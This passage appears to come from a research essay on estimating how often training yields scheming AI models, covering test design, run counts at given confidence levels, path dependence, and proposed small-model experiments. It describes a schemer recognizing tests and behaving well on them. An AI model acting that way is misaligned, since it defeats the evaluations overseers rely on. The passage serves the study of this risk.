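Tests outside the training data can distinguish between models that behave alike in training, as long as the models aren't trying to hide anything. In Hubinger's example, a network learns to distinguish blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the experimenter swaps the colours, the network always classifies by colour, so its training evidently favoured colour over shape. A schemer, however, may recognize a test and behave well on it. Evidence about schemers therefore has to come from situations that the model can't distinguish from a real opportunity to misbehave, or from methods that infer its goal from its internal workings.

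With a reliable test for scheming, researchers could estimate $\mu_T(A)$ directly by repeating the training. At 95% confidence, 11 runs without a schemer would be enough to reject a frequency of 25%, but it would take about 3,000 such runs to establish a frequency below 0.1%.

Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% are degrees of belief, not frequencies. Under high path dependence, a belief of 25% could mean that about one run in four produces a schemer. Under low path dependence, it would mean a 25% chance that nearly every run does and a 75% chance that almost none do, so a single well-tested run would be strong evidence about which is true. If runs differ, developers who could detect a schemer might remove the problem by training again with a new seed, but if all runs agree, they would have to change the training setup.

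Smaller experiments could test the assumptions behind each position. If Hubinger's simplicity argument is right, unintended goals should become more common as the intended goal takes longer to describe, with the model's abilities held fixed. Researchers could train many small models on tasks whose intended rules vary in complexity, then use altered inputs to test which rule each had learned. A steady rise in unintended rules would support the argument, while a flat or falling rate would weaken it. In networks small enough for guess and check, researchers could also compare how often training produced each rule with that rule's posterior probability. Close agreement would justify counting weights, while a large gap would mean that the question can only be answered by studying $\mu_T$ itself.

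Models that do not understand their own training could not scheme, so experiments on them would test the general link between counts and training outcomes. Finding no schemers among them would not support either side. Applying the results to scheming would still require evidence from models that understand their own training.
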